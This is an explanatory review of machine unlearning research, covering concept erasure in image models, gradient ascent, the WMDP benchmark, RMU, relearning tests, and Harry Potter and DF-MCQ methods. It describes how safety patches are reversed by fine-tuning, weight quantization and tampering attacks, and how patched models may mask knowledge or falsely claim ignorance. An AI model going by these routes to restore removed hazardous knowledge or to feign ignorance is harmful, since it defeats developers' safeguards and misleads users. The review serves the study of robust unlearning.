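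Deng and colleagues tried this on models patched with 12 methods, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and searched a list of 1,000 object names. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER named every erased object and no others. Accuracy was 100 per cent in nearly every setting, including models from which UCE had erased 20 objects at once. The lowest figure was 94 per cent, for ESD with five objects and for another method with ten. TRACER also worked on newer models, including FLUX.1, and on two video generators. It identified erased objects just as reliably when the method was designed to resist attack, as STEREO is.

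An alternative is to generate images of everything on the list with both models and compare them. For ESD models with five erased objects, this method found only 16.2 per cent of the erased objects, even though the researchers had supplied the number of erased objects. Erasure also damages related concepts, so changes in the images don't reliably show which concepts the developer meant to erase.

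An attacker needs both the original and the edited weights, so TRACER threatens developers who publish an edited version of a public model, but not companies like OpenAI that keep their image models private. An attacker with both sets can already generate the erased concept with the original model, but the edit also reveals which concept the developer chose to erase. If an artist or a private individual asked for the erasure, the edited weights may disclose the request and draw unwanted attention to that person.

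It is not known whether this works for faces. Deng and colleagues left faces out because the methods they tried also damaged other content when they removed a person, which made selective erasure hard to study. Identifying an artist's style worked nearly as well as identifying objects, with 92 per cent accuracy in the worst case.

The same technique could help someone check whether a developer has kept a promise to erase their work. A match would be good evidence that the developer had targeted the right name, but a few minutes of fine-tuning might still be enough to make the model draw in that person's style again.

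## Unlearning that scrambles answers on hazardous subjects

Researchers have tried to erase whole subjects from language models, mainly the parts of biology and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. After most of these attempts, the model answers questions on those subjects with nonsense, or does little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. A short retraining usually brings the knowledge back, as it does with erased objects in image models. Critics have asked whether the retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. According to the best evidence, most of the knowledge was still in the model before retraining.

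### Gradient ascent

A language model learns by gradient descent. For each token of the training text, the software calculates a loss, which is high if the model gave that token a low probability, and then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent changes one sign, so the weights move in the direction that raises it:

Learning: θ ← θ − λ∇L

Unlearning: θ ← θ + λ∇L

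Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and λ for the step size.

The loss on a token with probability p is −log p. If the model gives the next word of a forbidden answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Gradient ascent might cut the probability to 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.6, and then to 0.0001, which raises it to 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it indefinitely. The training also has no target for what the model should write instead, so the lost probability can go to any other token, sensible or not.

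Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to try this on language models. They applied gradient ascent to a small model, OPT-1.3B, using examples of harmful questions and answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had reached 60 or more, yet the model still gave harmful answers, probably because the loss measures one wording and a harmful answer can take many forms. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful questions with only blank space, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. For example, when asked which language all people in Europe speak, it wrote "Answer:" over and over.

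The researchers added two terms to the training objective to limit this damage. One penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on ordinary questions, and the other trained it to answer forbidden questions with unrelated text. In Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent with only the first term reduced harmful answers from 54 to 2 per cent, and it worked equally well on harmful questions outside the forget set. The researchers also trained the model on a Harry Potter novel and then tried to make it forget the book. Before unlearning, 81 per cent of their prompts produced text close to the original. Afterwards none did, and most replies consisted of a single repeated character. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which the model produced random words, such as "always" repeated many times.

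Yao and colleagues accepted nonsense as a reasonable outcome. They had only examples of what the model should not write, and they thought giving no answer was better than giving the false answers that a rival method produced.

Two observations by Yao and colleagues suggest that the model was recognising forbidden questions rather than losing the answers. When the forbidden and ordinary examples had different formats, the model could learn to decide what to write from the format alone. In an experiment on misleading questions, they explained that the model only had to learn which questions to answer and which not to. A model can learn to sort questions this way without losing any knowledge.

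Low scores on the forget set can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives the example of a patched model that was asked which language an author usually writes in. The probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the key word, "English".

Gradient ascent is still a common baseline, and it still has side effects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applied it to two older open models, which lowered their scores on hazardous subjects to near random guessing. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, also fell substantially.

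### The WMDP benchmark

Most of the later experiments measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a new unlearning method. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of the paper has 3,668.

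A public list of questions about weapons could help someone build one. The test's developers therefore chose questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of the dangerous information, and dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge of the same kind.

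It measures knowledge, but not whether a model can combine that knowledge into a plan. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, while a model with a high score may still be harmless. Their claim about low scores holds only if the knowledge is missing rather than masked.

### How Representation Misdirection works

The benchmark came with a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU works on the internal states from which a model computes its words, unlike gradient ascent, which works on the words themselves.

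Before training begins, the software draws a list of random numbers, u, and scales it to length 1. This is the random direction, and it stays the same throughout. The researchers then choose one layer of the model and feed it text from the forget set, which for biology consists of scientific papers. The forget loss measures how far the model's state at that layer is from a point a long way out in the random direction:

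L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

Here h_new is the state in the model being patched, c sets how far the point c·u is from the origin, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. Training lowers this loss, so the states on hazardous text move towards c·u.

The retain loss does the opposite job on ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia. It compares the patched model's states with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_old:

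L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

The full loss adds the two together, with a number α that sets how much the second one counts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

Suppose each state has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and c is 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B. The target is then (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with the state (1, −1) has a forget loss of 2.9² + 6.2², or about 46.9. If training moves that state to (3.5, 5), the loss drops to 0.2. An ordinary token whose state drifts from (0.5, 2) to (0.6, 1.9) has a retain loss of 0.02, but α for this model was 1,200, so that small drift adds 24 to the total loss. The large α therefore strongly penalizes changes to the model's states on ordinary text.

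The later layers cannot usefully process the states that RMU has displaced. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the states. Their first version, called CUT, pushed the states towards those of a novice in the subject, much as a steering vector might. They then found that the direction made no difference as long as the states became large enough, so they used a random one instead.

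RMU changes weights only in a chosen early layer and the two layers before it, so every later layer keeps its original weights. If a model stores part of its knowledge of biology in those later layers, RMU leaves that knowledge in place and only prevents the right signals from reaching it. This is a reason to suspect masking even before any test.

### Scores before and after

On ordinary multiple-choice tests, RMU did almost exactly what its designers wanted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which is a score for conversation quality. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

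| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Li and colleagues also adapted Yao and colleagues' method to Zephyr-7B. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5, while the general knowledge score fell to 44.7 and the conversation score to 1.00.

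General knowledge dropped only slightly, but the losses were larger in subjects close to the forbidden ones. The patched model did much worse on introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. The same thing happened when they used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B. Its score on the legal questions it was meant to forget fell from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, but its score on jurisprudence, which it was meant to retain, also fell, from 71.3 to 37.0. This may be partly due to the choice of ordinary text for the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless writing on biology and computing, but they got better results with general Wikipedia text because closely related material tended to bring the forgotten knowledge back. They did not remove chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage.

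*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes research which found that some unlearning methods accidentally train a model to treat words from the forget set as triggers. Even one of these words in a harmless question can make the answer worse. A nursing student who asks about a virus might get a garbled reply, though the student, unlike the users of Claude Fable 5, would see that something had gone wrong.

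### Early signs of removal

Two further tests seemed to show that RMU had removed the knowledge. Probes trained on the patched models' internal states did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers. Li and colleagues then ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The original model answered within 50 steps of the search. The patched model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. One of its replies repeated part of the question, then the word "More" over and over.

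Those results provide little evidence about the weights, because a probe reads the internal states that RMU scrambles, and two prompts are a very small sample.

However, when Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral 7B and then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity texts from the forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from models whose weights anyone can download. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could let customers fine-tune a model and then reapply RMU before deploying it.

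The experiment still doesn't show whether unlearning removed the capability or only masked it, because the forget set covers the same material as the test, and training on it may have taught the model the answers.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 test to avoid this difficulty. The developer applies the patch to a set of independent facts. The tester then splits the set at random, retrains the patched model on one part, T, and measures its accuracy on the other part, V.

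One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and the years they happened. Suppose T includes the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V includes the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980. The first fact gives no information about the second. If the patched model dates Pac-Man correctly after being retrained on T, the year must already have been stored in its weights, because T could not have supplied it.

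Retraining on T can restore accuracy on V because the patch treated T and V alike. If the patch gave the model a general tendency to get these questions wrong, training on T reverses that tendency, and the model can answer the questions in V again. If the patch destroyed the facts, accuracy on V should stay near 25 per cent however long the model trains on T.

Deeb and Roger built four sets of this kind. One used the historical years, another used MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, and a third was a reduced version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap or test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger used software to discard similar ones and kept 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The fourth set contained random birth years for invented people, which the researchers taught the model before trying to remove them.

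The experiments compared three unlearning methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second was RMU, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. Each method was strengthened as far as possible without the model losing more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. The unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in both formats.

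Their measure of success, the recovery rate, compares the patched model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

Recovery rate = accuracy of patched model on V after retraining ÷ accuracy of original model on V after retraining

If the original model scores 70 per cent and the patched model scores 63, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. A model with no recoverable knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so its recovery rate in this example would be 36 per cent rather than zero.

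| Method | Recovery rate, facts from original training | Recovery rate, invented birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | Above 88% | High |
| Training on wrong answers | Above 88% | Below 35% |

None of the methods removed much information about facts the model had learned in its original training. With 157 questions in each test and two runs, chance could shift a score by about 5.5 percentage points, far too little to explain a recovery this large. Deeb and Roger also tested the copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had patched and published, in case their own version of RMU was at fault. They recovered most of the lost accuracy there too.

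Applying RMU more strongly did not remove the dates. The researchers increased its strength until the model scored 25 per cent on the material it was supposed to retain, which is no better than guessing. The model was then unfit for ordinary use, but retraining it on some of the historical years still brought back most of the others.

### The invented birthdays

The birthday results are the exception. Deeb and Roger recovered the birthdays in the first version of the study, but a reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and they found that some of their invented people appeared more than once with different years of birth. After they corrected the list, they could no longer recover most of the birthdays from models trained to forget them with gradient difference or wrong answers.

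A recovery rate below 35 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays. The test recovered birthdays that Deeb and Roger had deliberately hidden in half of a model's layers, so it could have found these too if they had only been hidden.

Deeb and Roger suspect that a model holds facts from a brief fine-tuning more superficially than facts from its original training, which would make the fine-tuned facts easier to erase. They tested only one set of such facts, so this is a conjecture. Several popular tests of unlearning begin by fine-tuning a model on made-up material, such as the invented authors in TOFU. If they are right, a method could do well on such a test and still fail to remove the biology that a model learned from millions of documents.

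### Whether a test can teach the answers

Feng and colleagues raised the general form of the objection in 2025. They argued that many tests put substantial new information into the model and so teach what they are supposed to detect, while others reward the model for spurious patterns in the questions. Published results may therefore make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. They proposed that future tests add as little new information as possible ("minimal information injection") and take account of the task used to measure forgetting ("downstream task awareness").

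Retraining a model on the forget set and then testing it on the same subject breaks the first principle. Deeb and Roger's design follows that principle much more closely, because the information their retraining adds is about other facts.

Spurious patterns are harder to exclude. If the people who wrote the questions tended to make the right option the longest, a model could learn this pattern from T and use it on V without knowing any of the facts. The recovery rate would not rule this out, because the original model would learn the pattern too. If the pattern alone were enough to score 50 per cent and the original model scored 70 per cent, a model that knew none of the facts would have a recovery rate of 71 per cent.

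A control model never trained on the facts would settle the matter. Deeb and Roger had one for the birthdays, and it scored at most about six points above guessing. They could not have one for the other sets because no copy of Llama 3 exists that never read about history or biology. But the historical questions closely resemble the birthday questions, with four years to choose from, so the birthday control is probably a fair guide to how much the format helps a model guess. In the example about Juan Carlos, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a vague sense of the period would not help much. The objection is stronger for the WMDP questions, which people wrote in full sentences and which still include some neighbouring topics after filtering.

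### Recovery by compression

When knowledge returns after numerical compression, it is harder to attribute to new learning, because compression involves no training and no new text. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values so that the model takes up less memory. People who run open models on their own computers often quantize them first. A 4-bit version allows 16 values, and an 8-bit version allows 256.

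*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding a model's weights to compress it can undo unlearning. In one example, the model returned to about 89 per cent of its earlier knowledge. To avoid damaging the rest of the model, unlearning methods change the weights very little, and rounding can erase such small changes. Suppose a weight is 0.412 in the original model and 0.431 after unlearning. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.4, and the compressed models have the same weight there. With 256 allowed values over the same range, the gaps are only about 0.006, and the two weights stay different.

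Figures in a post on the forum LessWrong, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, fit this explanation. They show the probability each model assigned to the correct answers in the forget set. The unpatched model's probability was 0.992, and forgetting counted as successful below 0.104.

| Method | After the patch | 8-bit version | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 |
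| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 |

The 8-bit versions hardly changed. The 4-bit versions of the first two models recovered about two-thirds of what they had lost on the forgotten subject, and their performance on other material stayed the same or improved. Rounding the weights adds no information about that subject, so the knowledge must already have been in them. Restoring it in these cases takes almost no effort and could happen by accident, just as a company can restore an image model's ability to depict an erased celebrity by fine-tuning it on other faces.

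SimNPO withstood rounding of the weights much better, perhaps because it changed them more. Unlearning that survives rounding could still fail when someone retrains the model.

### Larger comparisons

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) released 64 patched models for researchers to attack. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states instead of its prompt. They concluded that it can easily undo even defences designed to withstand it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, is entirely about the reversibility of unlearning.

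*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes earlier work by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive set of attacks on models patched against WMDP. With full or partial access to the models' internals, they too found that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to refuse, and that both mainly obscured what the model knew.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) offers an explanation for why some patches had seemed to resist retraining. The researchers retrained published models, including some from Che and colleagues, on the WMDP biology questions, leaving out the ones used for testing. Each run ended when the model passed 60 per cent or became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Several patches slowed the recovery, but only when the learning rate, the size of each training step, was small. None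 of them prevented it once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

The ordinary WMDP questions overlap, so some of that recovery may have been new learning. The learning-rate result still matters, because researchers who try only one or two rates can mistake delayed recovery for a successful defence. Deeb and Roger found the same problem with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's states on harmful text. When they searched a wider range of training settings, they got the RepNoise model to do as well as the original did after the same fine-tuning.

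### Methods built to resist relearning

Researchers have responded with patches designed to survive retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines one such patch, BECON, with NPO, the common unlearning method that left some knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors behind. The experiments tested Zephyr-7B on hazardous biology questions. With NPO alone, the model answered 26 per cent correctly before retraining, 51 per cent after three passes through the retraining material, and 63 per cent when the researchers increased that material to 60 examples. Li and colleagues had measured the unpatched model at 63.7 per cent, so NPO's effect had almost disappeared. With BECON added, the model reached only 36 per cent after retraining on the same 60 examples.

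These examples came from the forget set, so the test may have taught the model some of the answers. That makes BECON's result more impressive, since the model still scored near the bottom of the scale. But BECON aims to make a model hard to retrain, so the low score may mean only that the model is slow to learn. The test also used only sixty examples, and larger training steps have overcome this kind of resistance before.

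*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's design and reports the most promising figures so far. Its method, MCU, concentrates on the minor components of a model's internal states, which are the directions in which those states vary least. The researchers combined MCU with two other techniques and applied the combination to Llama 3.1 8B. The patched model scored 22.8 per cent on the reduced set of biology questions. After retraining on some of the forgotten facts, it scored 26.4 per cent on the others, which is about what guessing would give. It still scored 64.5 per cent on MMLU, so the patch had not destroyed the model.

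The same study also strengthened RMU with CIR, one of the two techniques it had combined with MCU, and tested it on cybersecurity. The score rose from 28.0 to 50.5 per cent after retraining. The two results cover different subjects, so the gap between them does not measure how much MCU contributes.

If the biology result holds up, it would be the first strong sign in these experiments that a patch can remove facts a model learned in its original training. It would not be proof, because a patch that hid each fact separately could still pass Deeb and Roger's test. The researchers also developed MCU with this test in mind. Compressing the model and retraining it with a much wider range of learning rates would be a harder test, because earlier patches failed under both.

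## Unlearning that substitutes plausible wrong answers

Gradient ascent and RMU make a model's answers about a forbidden subject incoherent. Other researchers have trained models to give plausible wrong answers instead. The best-known attempt made a version of Llama 2 describe Harry Potter as a British actor, but in later tests the model could still answer questions about the books. Critics argue that a model that has really unlearned something should be uncertain and say it doesn't know. Such an answer is less likely to mislead the user, but a model can learn to give it without losing the knowledge.

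### How "Who's Harry Potter?" works

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Training the model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and their unlearning took about one. They rejected gradient ascent, which penalises the model for predicting the text correctly, because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" damages the model's grasp of "my name is". And if the text names Harry's best friends, penalising "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the likeliest answer.

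They wanted to replace each word with the one a model never trained on the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions by combining two techniques.

The first technique trains a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced copy brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't mention him. Given "His best friends were", it continues with Ron and Hermione. If a word scores higher in the reinforced copy than in the original model, it is probably specific to the books, so the formula lowers its score:

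v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of raw scores, one for every possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases count. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. With invented scores, the calculation for "His best friends were" might look like this:

| Next word | Original | Reinforced | Increase | Generic score |
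|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 |
| Sarah | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| both | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

"Sarah" now has the highest score and becomes the word the model should learn to predict.

This works badly when the original model already gives a name a very high probability, because further training hardly raises the score. For those cases, the researchers used a second technique. They had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 terms from the books with generic equivalents, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They then substituted the equivalents into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. For example, a sentence that began "Harry Potter studies" became one about Jon, who could be studying any subject. In the combined method, these predictions replace v_baseline in the formula.

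Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered books, with the generic predictions as the training targets. The model learned to continue a sentence about Harry as it would have continued one about Jon.

After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22 per cent to zero. The patched model gave Harry a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. A "familiarity" score, based on how much knowledge of the books the model revealed when completing 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. None of the model's scores on seven general tests fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

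The researchers found a few leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. They considered this encyclopedia-level knowledge that can be acquired without the books, and they published the model so that others could look for more leaks.

### What the model still knew

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the published model. They suspected that the familiarity score favoured this kind of patch, because a model gets a high score only by writing terms from the books, and the patch trains it not to write them. So they wrote 1,239 trivia questions. The patched model did slightly better than the original on the short-answer version, and only slightly worse when it had to choose between two answers. Probes could also read the answers to easy questions from its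 internal states as accurately as from the original's.

On another quiz, with four options per question, the original model scored 66.4 per cent and the patched model scored 58.6 per cent (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024, *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*).

The evidence from other languages is mixed. When Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, the patched model still scored lower than the original, though the original did poorly too. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that direct questions in Russian easily brought out facts about Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape. In the first test the model had to continue a story, while in the second it had to give a basic fact.

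Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the patched model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books. This brought its familiarity score close to the original model's, but may have taught it some of the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem. They trained Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter material, patched it by Eldan and Russinovich's method, and then retrained it on passages from the books with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When given a question about the character who campaigns for house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterwards.

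The name must therefore still have been in the weights. Hu and colleagues recovered it in more than 70 per cent of attempts after a few unlearning steps, but less often after more steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes such recoveries more to similar sentence structure than to a shared topic.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) later strengthened the method, making the patched model more resistant to jailbreaks, translated prompts and prompts containing extracts from the books. These tests changed only the prompt, not the weights.

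### The argument that wrong answers only hide knowledge

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that training a model on wrong answers adds knowledge instead of removing it, and they call this obfuscation. They picture a model's knowledge as a network of links, one of which might connect the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to his birthplace, Rantzau. Training the model to say that he was born in Berlin adds a second link but leaves the first intact, so a well-chosen question can still draw out the correct answer.

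They define unlearning by the model's uncertainty, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y), for every possible answer y

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one answer, and highest when all answers are equally likely. With five equally likely options, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. A model has unlearned a fact if its entropy on the question roughly equals that of a model trained on the same data without the fact. Sun and colleagues add that a well-behaved chatbot that lacks the fact will say it has no information, which they call a refusal, although it is a statement of ignorance.

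Researchers use three kinds of question to test whether a fact has been removed from a model or only obscured. An open question, such as where Wattenbach was born, shows whether the model invents an answer or responds "I don't know." A yes-or-no question, such as "Was he born in Rantzau?", tests whether the model links him to a particular place. A multiple-choice question lists the true answer beside false ones, including one the model learned during obfuscation. If the fact was only obscured, the model may still choose the true answer when it is listed.

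### Flattening the answers

Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to find every option equally likely. The software has the model write 20 passages about a person and turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. It doesn't need to know the right answers. Training then reduces the distance between the model's probabilities for the options, P, and a flat distribution, U:

L_unlearn = Σ D_KL(P ‖ U), summed over the questions

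For five options, D_KL equals 1.61 minus the entropy of P. If a model gives Rantzau 92 per cent and four other towns 2 per cent each, its entropy is 0.39 and the loss is 1.22. If it gives all five towns 20 per cent, the loss is zero. A second term keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities close to what they were, so that it doesn't learn to spread probability evenly across the options for everyone.

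The main comparison was with WHP+, a refined version of the Harry Potter method introduced in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Sun and colleagues used both methods to make Llama 3.1 8B forget real but little-known people, two at a time.

| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions: says it has no information | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| True statements: says yes | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
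| False statements: says yes | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Five options: picks the right one | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Five options, neighbouring facts the model should keep: picks the right one | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The multiple-choice results support the claim that WHP+ hides knowledge, since 36.7 per cent is well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The yes-or-no results don't count as evidence either way, because WHP+ agreed with every statement, true or false.

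### Whether uncertainty is another mask

DF-MCQ clearly changes what the model says, but its evaluation included no relearning test. It also had no control model trained without the facts, although the method's definition of unlearning depends on such a control. Entropy and statements of ignorance are both properties of the output, like the familiarity score that misled the earlier researchers.

The patch is also a LoRA add-on, so detaching it would restore everything the model knew about Wattenbach. A developer could merge the add-on into the weights before releasing the model, but nobody has measured how much retraining would then bring the facts back. The closest evidence comes from Deeb and Roger, who tested a related method that trains a model on every wrong option. Retraining the model on other facts recovered most of the lost accuracy.

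The multiple-choice score is weak evidence of removal because DF-MCQ trains the model on questions in that format. The training made the model worse at multiple-choice questions about neighbouring facts, but not at open questions about them. This suggests that the model partly learned to spread its probability evenly across the options in multiple-choice questions.

The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test, since the model did not train on them. Sun and colleagues had to instruct it to answer yes or no, and it then agreed with true statements somewhat more often than with false ones. The difference could be a trace of the original knowledge, but there were only 23 true statements, and a model can guess a nationality from a name alone.

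The same point about names gives reason to doubt that perfectly flat predictions show ignorance. A model that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach would probably still favour German-sounding towns. DF-MCQ's entropy was 1.61, the maximum, for all five pairs of people. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch. A model retrained without the forgotten material had sharper preferences among the answers than one trained on the averaged predictions for many substitute names.

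That averaging also makes it harder to distinguish obfuscation from unlearning. When Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions for 20 substitute names, more than 90 per cent of their model's answers stated that the information was unavailable. They had trained it only on altered predictions about other people, which Sun and colleagues would class as obfuscation. Sun and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning, and suggest that enough obfuscation would eventually amount to removal.

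DF-MCQ training never shows the model a sentence such as "I have no information", yet the model starts to say it. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is gone. But they adjusted the learning rate until the model responded this way, and Llama 3.1 may already have learned to claim ignorance about unfamiliar names, so the training might only have made a familiar name look unfamiliar.

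A model can easily claim ignorance without any unlearning of its weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a guardrail alone made Llama 2 say it had never heard of Hagrid's magical creatures. Ren and colleagues put training on "I don't know" in the same category as training on wrong answers, because both may leave the knowledge in the model.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology still did well on multiple-choice questions about it. They also gave the same training to a model patched with RMU. That model declined 63.4 per cent of open questions, but only 26.2 per cent both when first asked and in a follow-up.

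The researchers then added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions. Models patched by gradient ascent and its variants often chose it, but they chose it about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers moved the option around, the models picked it about as often as chance would predict, because they had learned to prefer the last option regardless of what it said.

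Sun and colleagues have therefore shown that DF-MCQ masks better than WHP+, but not that it removes anything. A stronger test would be to merge the add-on into the weights and then run Deeb and Roger's retraining test, with a never-trained control.

### What an unlearned model should say

Researchers disagree about the right output partly because they have different goals. Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to write what a model never trained on the books would have written. Gu and colleagues want it to be honest with users, and consider an invented substitute more misleading than an admission of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also require that the model not invent facts, yet their single-name version invents more and came closer to the retrained model. A model never trained on a subject may well make something up, so copying its behaviour can conflict with being honest.

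Gandikota and colleagues propose that the model should write fluently, as a novice would. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory or ELM, adapts the idea behind Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota also worked on. It compares how likely the original model finds a text X after an introduction that presents the writer as a novice (c₊) and after one that presents an expert (c₋):

P_new(X) ∝ P_old(X) × [P_old(X | c₊) ÷ P_old(X | c₋)]^η

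Suppose the next word is either a technical term, with a probability of 60 per cent, or a vague one, at 40 per cent. The novice would use the technical term 20 per cent of the time and the expert 80 per cent. With η = 1, the technical term's weight becomes 0.6 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.15, and the vague word's becomes 0.4 × (0.8/0.2) = 1.6. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.75, lowers the technical term's probability to about 9 per cent.

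ELM cut Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent, and its replies were more fluent than those of a model trained with RMU. But one reply to a question about viruses and vaccines included "This sounds too dangerous to pursue", a judgement that a model with no knowledge of the subject would have no basis for. For smaller models, the researchers had added training that labels the subject harmful and changes the topic.

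Unlike Sun and colleagues, the ELM researchers retrained the patched model on the forget set. Its biology score rose to 42.2 per cent, well short of the original model's. They describe the unlearning as harder to reverse, but report no control and no search over training settings, and ELM is also a LoRA add-on.

The four kinds of reply have different costs for somebody who can't tell invention from fact.

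| Reply | Example | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of ignorance | DF-MCQ "couldn't find any information" on the historian Benedetto Varchi | May conclude that little is known about him |
| Noise | A model patched with NPO repeated tokens when asked about Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller | Gets no answer, but can see that something is wrong |
| Invention | WHP+ said that Varchi was born in New York City | Believes something false and has no reason to check |
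| Fluent novice | ELM turned a question about a virus into a ramble about computer viruses and video games | Wastes time, and may pick up false claims along the way |

Invented details do little harm in fiction, such as a story in which a boy called Harry has friends called Sarah and Emily, but they can do real harm in biography or medicine. WHP+ produced the false claim that Wattenbach was Chancellor of Germany, and a model patched with RMU gave a made-up description of Vioxx, a drug withdrawn because of serious heart risks. The false facts can also spread to subjects that nobody wanted to change. WHP+ placed the village of Rantzau in New York State, which would have misled a user with a permitted question about German geography.

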